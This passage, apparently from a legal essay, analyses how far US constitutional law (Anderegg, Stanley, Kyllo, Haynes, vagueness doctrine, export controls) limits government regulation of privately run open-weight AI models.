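Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and sending such images to a minor. They allege that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, which he installed on his own laptop and modified with components that changed the images it could generate. The government conceded that the images showed no real child.

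Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge in February 2025, relying on *Stanley*. He kept the other three charges, and prosecutors appealed on March 3, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks*. The Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on August 25, 2026, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*.

The prosecutors had tried to use the Commerce Clause to get around *Stanley*. They planned to meet the statute's jurisdictional element by proving that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Judge John Lee replied that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly moved in interstate commerce too. Lee was reluctant to let a jurisdictional element decide a question about rights, because it gives Congress authority over the conduct but usually has nothing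 to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The same element may be the government's best way to reach home users under the commerce power, but after *Anderegg* it would not help against a First Amendment defense in the Seventh Circuit.

The government also argued that offenders could use generated images to groom children, that the images might normalize abuse, and that banning them would shrink the market for real ones. Finally, it argued that real and generated images were becoming harder to tell apart, which made it harder to prove that an image showed a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), and Lee thought that lower courts had to follow that decision despite advances in AI.

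In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. If running a model is protected speech, Congress therefore could not easily ban every private fine-tune on the ground that officials can't tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones, although a similar argument about indistinguishable marijuana succeeded in *Raich*.

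The decision concerns only the possession of images, and nobody charged Anderegg with possessing the model. He had also claimed a right to produce obscene material at home, but the production charge is still pending. Fine-tuning (case 2) and training from scratch (case 3) both involve making something, so *Anderegg* supports a right to do them less strongly than a right to keep a file.

Receiving a file may also be easier to punish than possessing it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a man's First Amendment challenge to his jury conviction under the same statute for receiving obscene anime images. The court reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children shown are real or fictional.

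Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* asked the Supreme Court for guidance. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints their concurrence, in which Lee quotes Justice Thomas's 2002 opinion. Thomas thought that if technology made the laws against real images unenforceable, the government might have a compelling interest in restricting some lawful speech. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the justices to clarify the law.

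### What agents would need to search a home computer

Agents normally need a warrant to search a home computer without the owner's consent. A judge must find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what agents may search for. In Anderegg's case, Meta reported images that someone had sent to a minor on Instagram, and investigators traced the account to him. Investigators would rarely get a tip like that about a fine-tuned model that never leaves the house.

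Businesses in a few closely regulated industries have less protection from searches. Inspectors may enter liquor and gun dealers' premises without a warrant if a statute limits when and how they inspect, and licensed distillers must admit revenue officers at any hour. In 2015 the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Computing is not among them, and the exception covers business premises, not ordinary homes.

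Congress could still authorize inspections of homes, but officials would need a warrant if the owner refused. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections, the Court let inspectors get a warrant without suspecting any particular resident if the inspection follows reasonable general standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area. This kind of warrant would suit a safety check on registered training equipment, but a search for evidence of a crime requires ordinary probable cause. A judge might also worry about the other private information on a computer. In 2014, the Court cited the amount of private information on cell phones when it required warrants to search the phones of people under arrest.

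### Usage logs and chips that report

Investigators could avoid searching the home by asking companies for records. People generally have no Fourth Amendment claim to information they have given to a company, although the Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for long histories of phone locations. A hosting site's record of one download reveals much less, so agents could probably get it with a subpoena. It would show that someone obtained a model, but not what they did with it afterwards.

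Companies may also report what they find on their own servers. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) describes a challenge by Adam Blocker, who argued that Dropbox's report of his stored files amounted to a government search. The Seventh Circuit was skeptical. But agents would need a warrant to read a log on the user's own disk.

Electricity use could be another clue that someone is running or fine-tuning a model at home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for the heat of marijuana lamps, and the Court held that this was a search. A graphics card running for days also gives off heat. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that a city searched homes when its smart meters recorded electricity use every 15 minutes. The court found this reasonable because the city wasn't looking for crimes, but warned that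 its conclusion might change if police had easy access to the data.

If Congress required graphics cards to report training runs to the government, the Fourth Amendment could apply even though private companies make the cards. A private company's search can count as a government search if federal rules require or strongly encourage it, as the Supreme Court held in a 1989 case about drug tests for railroad workers. The closest precedent for the chip is *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether with the seller's consent, and the buyers took the can home. The Court held that installing the beeper violated nobody's rights, but that monitoring it inside a private house without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. By that reasoning, Congress could probably require the hardware feature, but reports from inside a home would count as searches.

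The government might design a chip that reported only files on a list of banned models. The Court has held that a drug dog's sniff of a car during a traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only contraband. But that reasoning may not extend to a home. The check would also work poorly, because it would recognize an unmodified download but miss one whose weights had changed when a fine-tune was merged into them.

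### When registration is a confession

Miles Haynes pleaded guilty under the National Firearms Act to possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun. At the time, the Act required people to register a weapon if they had obtained it without following the Act's other rules on making and transferring guns. Registering therefore came close to admitting a crime, and federal officials shared the information with local police.

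In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination was a complete defense to charges of failing to register a firearm under the National Firearms Act or possessing an unregistered one. Congress rewrote the Act that year, putting the duty to register on makers and sellers and barring prosecutors from using the information against people for earlier offenses. The Court upheld the new version in 1971.

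A registry of everyone who trains a model above a certain size would probably survive a challenge under the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, because most of the people on it would be doing something lawful. A law that banned certain models and required their owners to register them would have the same defect as the law in *Haynes*, because it would force owners to report their own crimes. So would a duty to report having removed a model's safeguards, if removing them were a crime. Congress could avoid the problem by letting existing owners register without penalty or by forbidding the use of their registrations as evidence. Corporations cannot claim the privilege, so the problem would arise only with individuals.

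The same protection could matter after a lawful search. Courts disagree about when the government can make the owner of a seized, encrypted disk unlock it. Some judges treat a password as testimony, and others allow an order to unlock the disk if the government already knows what is on it.

### Defining the forbidden model

A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". A ban on models that pose "a serious risk to public safety" would have a similar weakness, especially because the risk depends on who is using the model.

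A computing threshold is more precise, but a home user can't tell from a model's weights how many operations the developer used to train it, and some companies don't publish the figure. Congress could ask an agency to publish a list of named models, which anyone could check. Congress would then have to say how much a person must change a listed model before it becomes a new one. A rule covering "any model derived from" a listed one would be easier to understand, but it would also cover harmless fine-tunes.

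Requiring prosecutors to prove that owners knew their model's safeguards were weakened would protect hobbyists who weaken them by accident, which fine-tuning can do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court read the National Firearms Act to require similar proof that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically. Without such a requirement, prosecutors could charge someone who had trained a model on their own cooking recipes and never tested whether it still refused dangerous requests.

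### Could an agency act without a new law?

An agency would probably need a new statute to regulate private use. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and in February 2026 the justices held that the 1977 emergency powers act did not let the President impose tariffs. *Bond* similarly requires a clear statement from Congress before courts read a federal law to cover local conduct. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

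On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order relied on a 2018 export control statute and an existing regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented because it targeted people merely using a model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considered the legal authority plausible. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive* (2026), so no court had to rule on it.

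The department would have more trouble with open weights. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, which describes a model anyone can download. The order also depended on Anthropic's control over access to its models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose that control once they publish the weights, so export rules work only at the right chokepoints. An American who runs a downloaded model at home is also not exporting anything.
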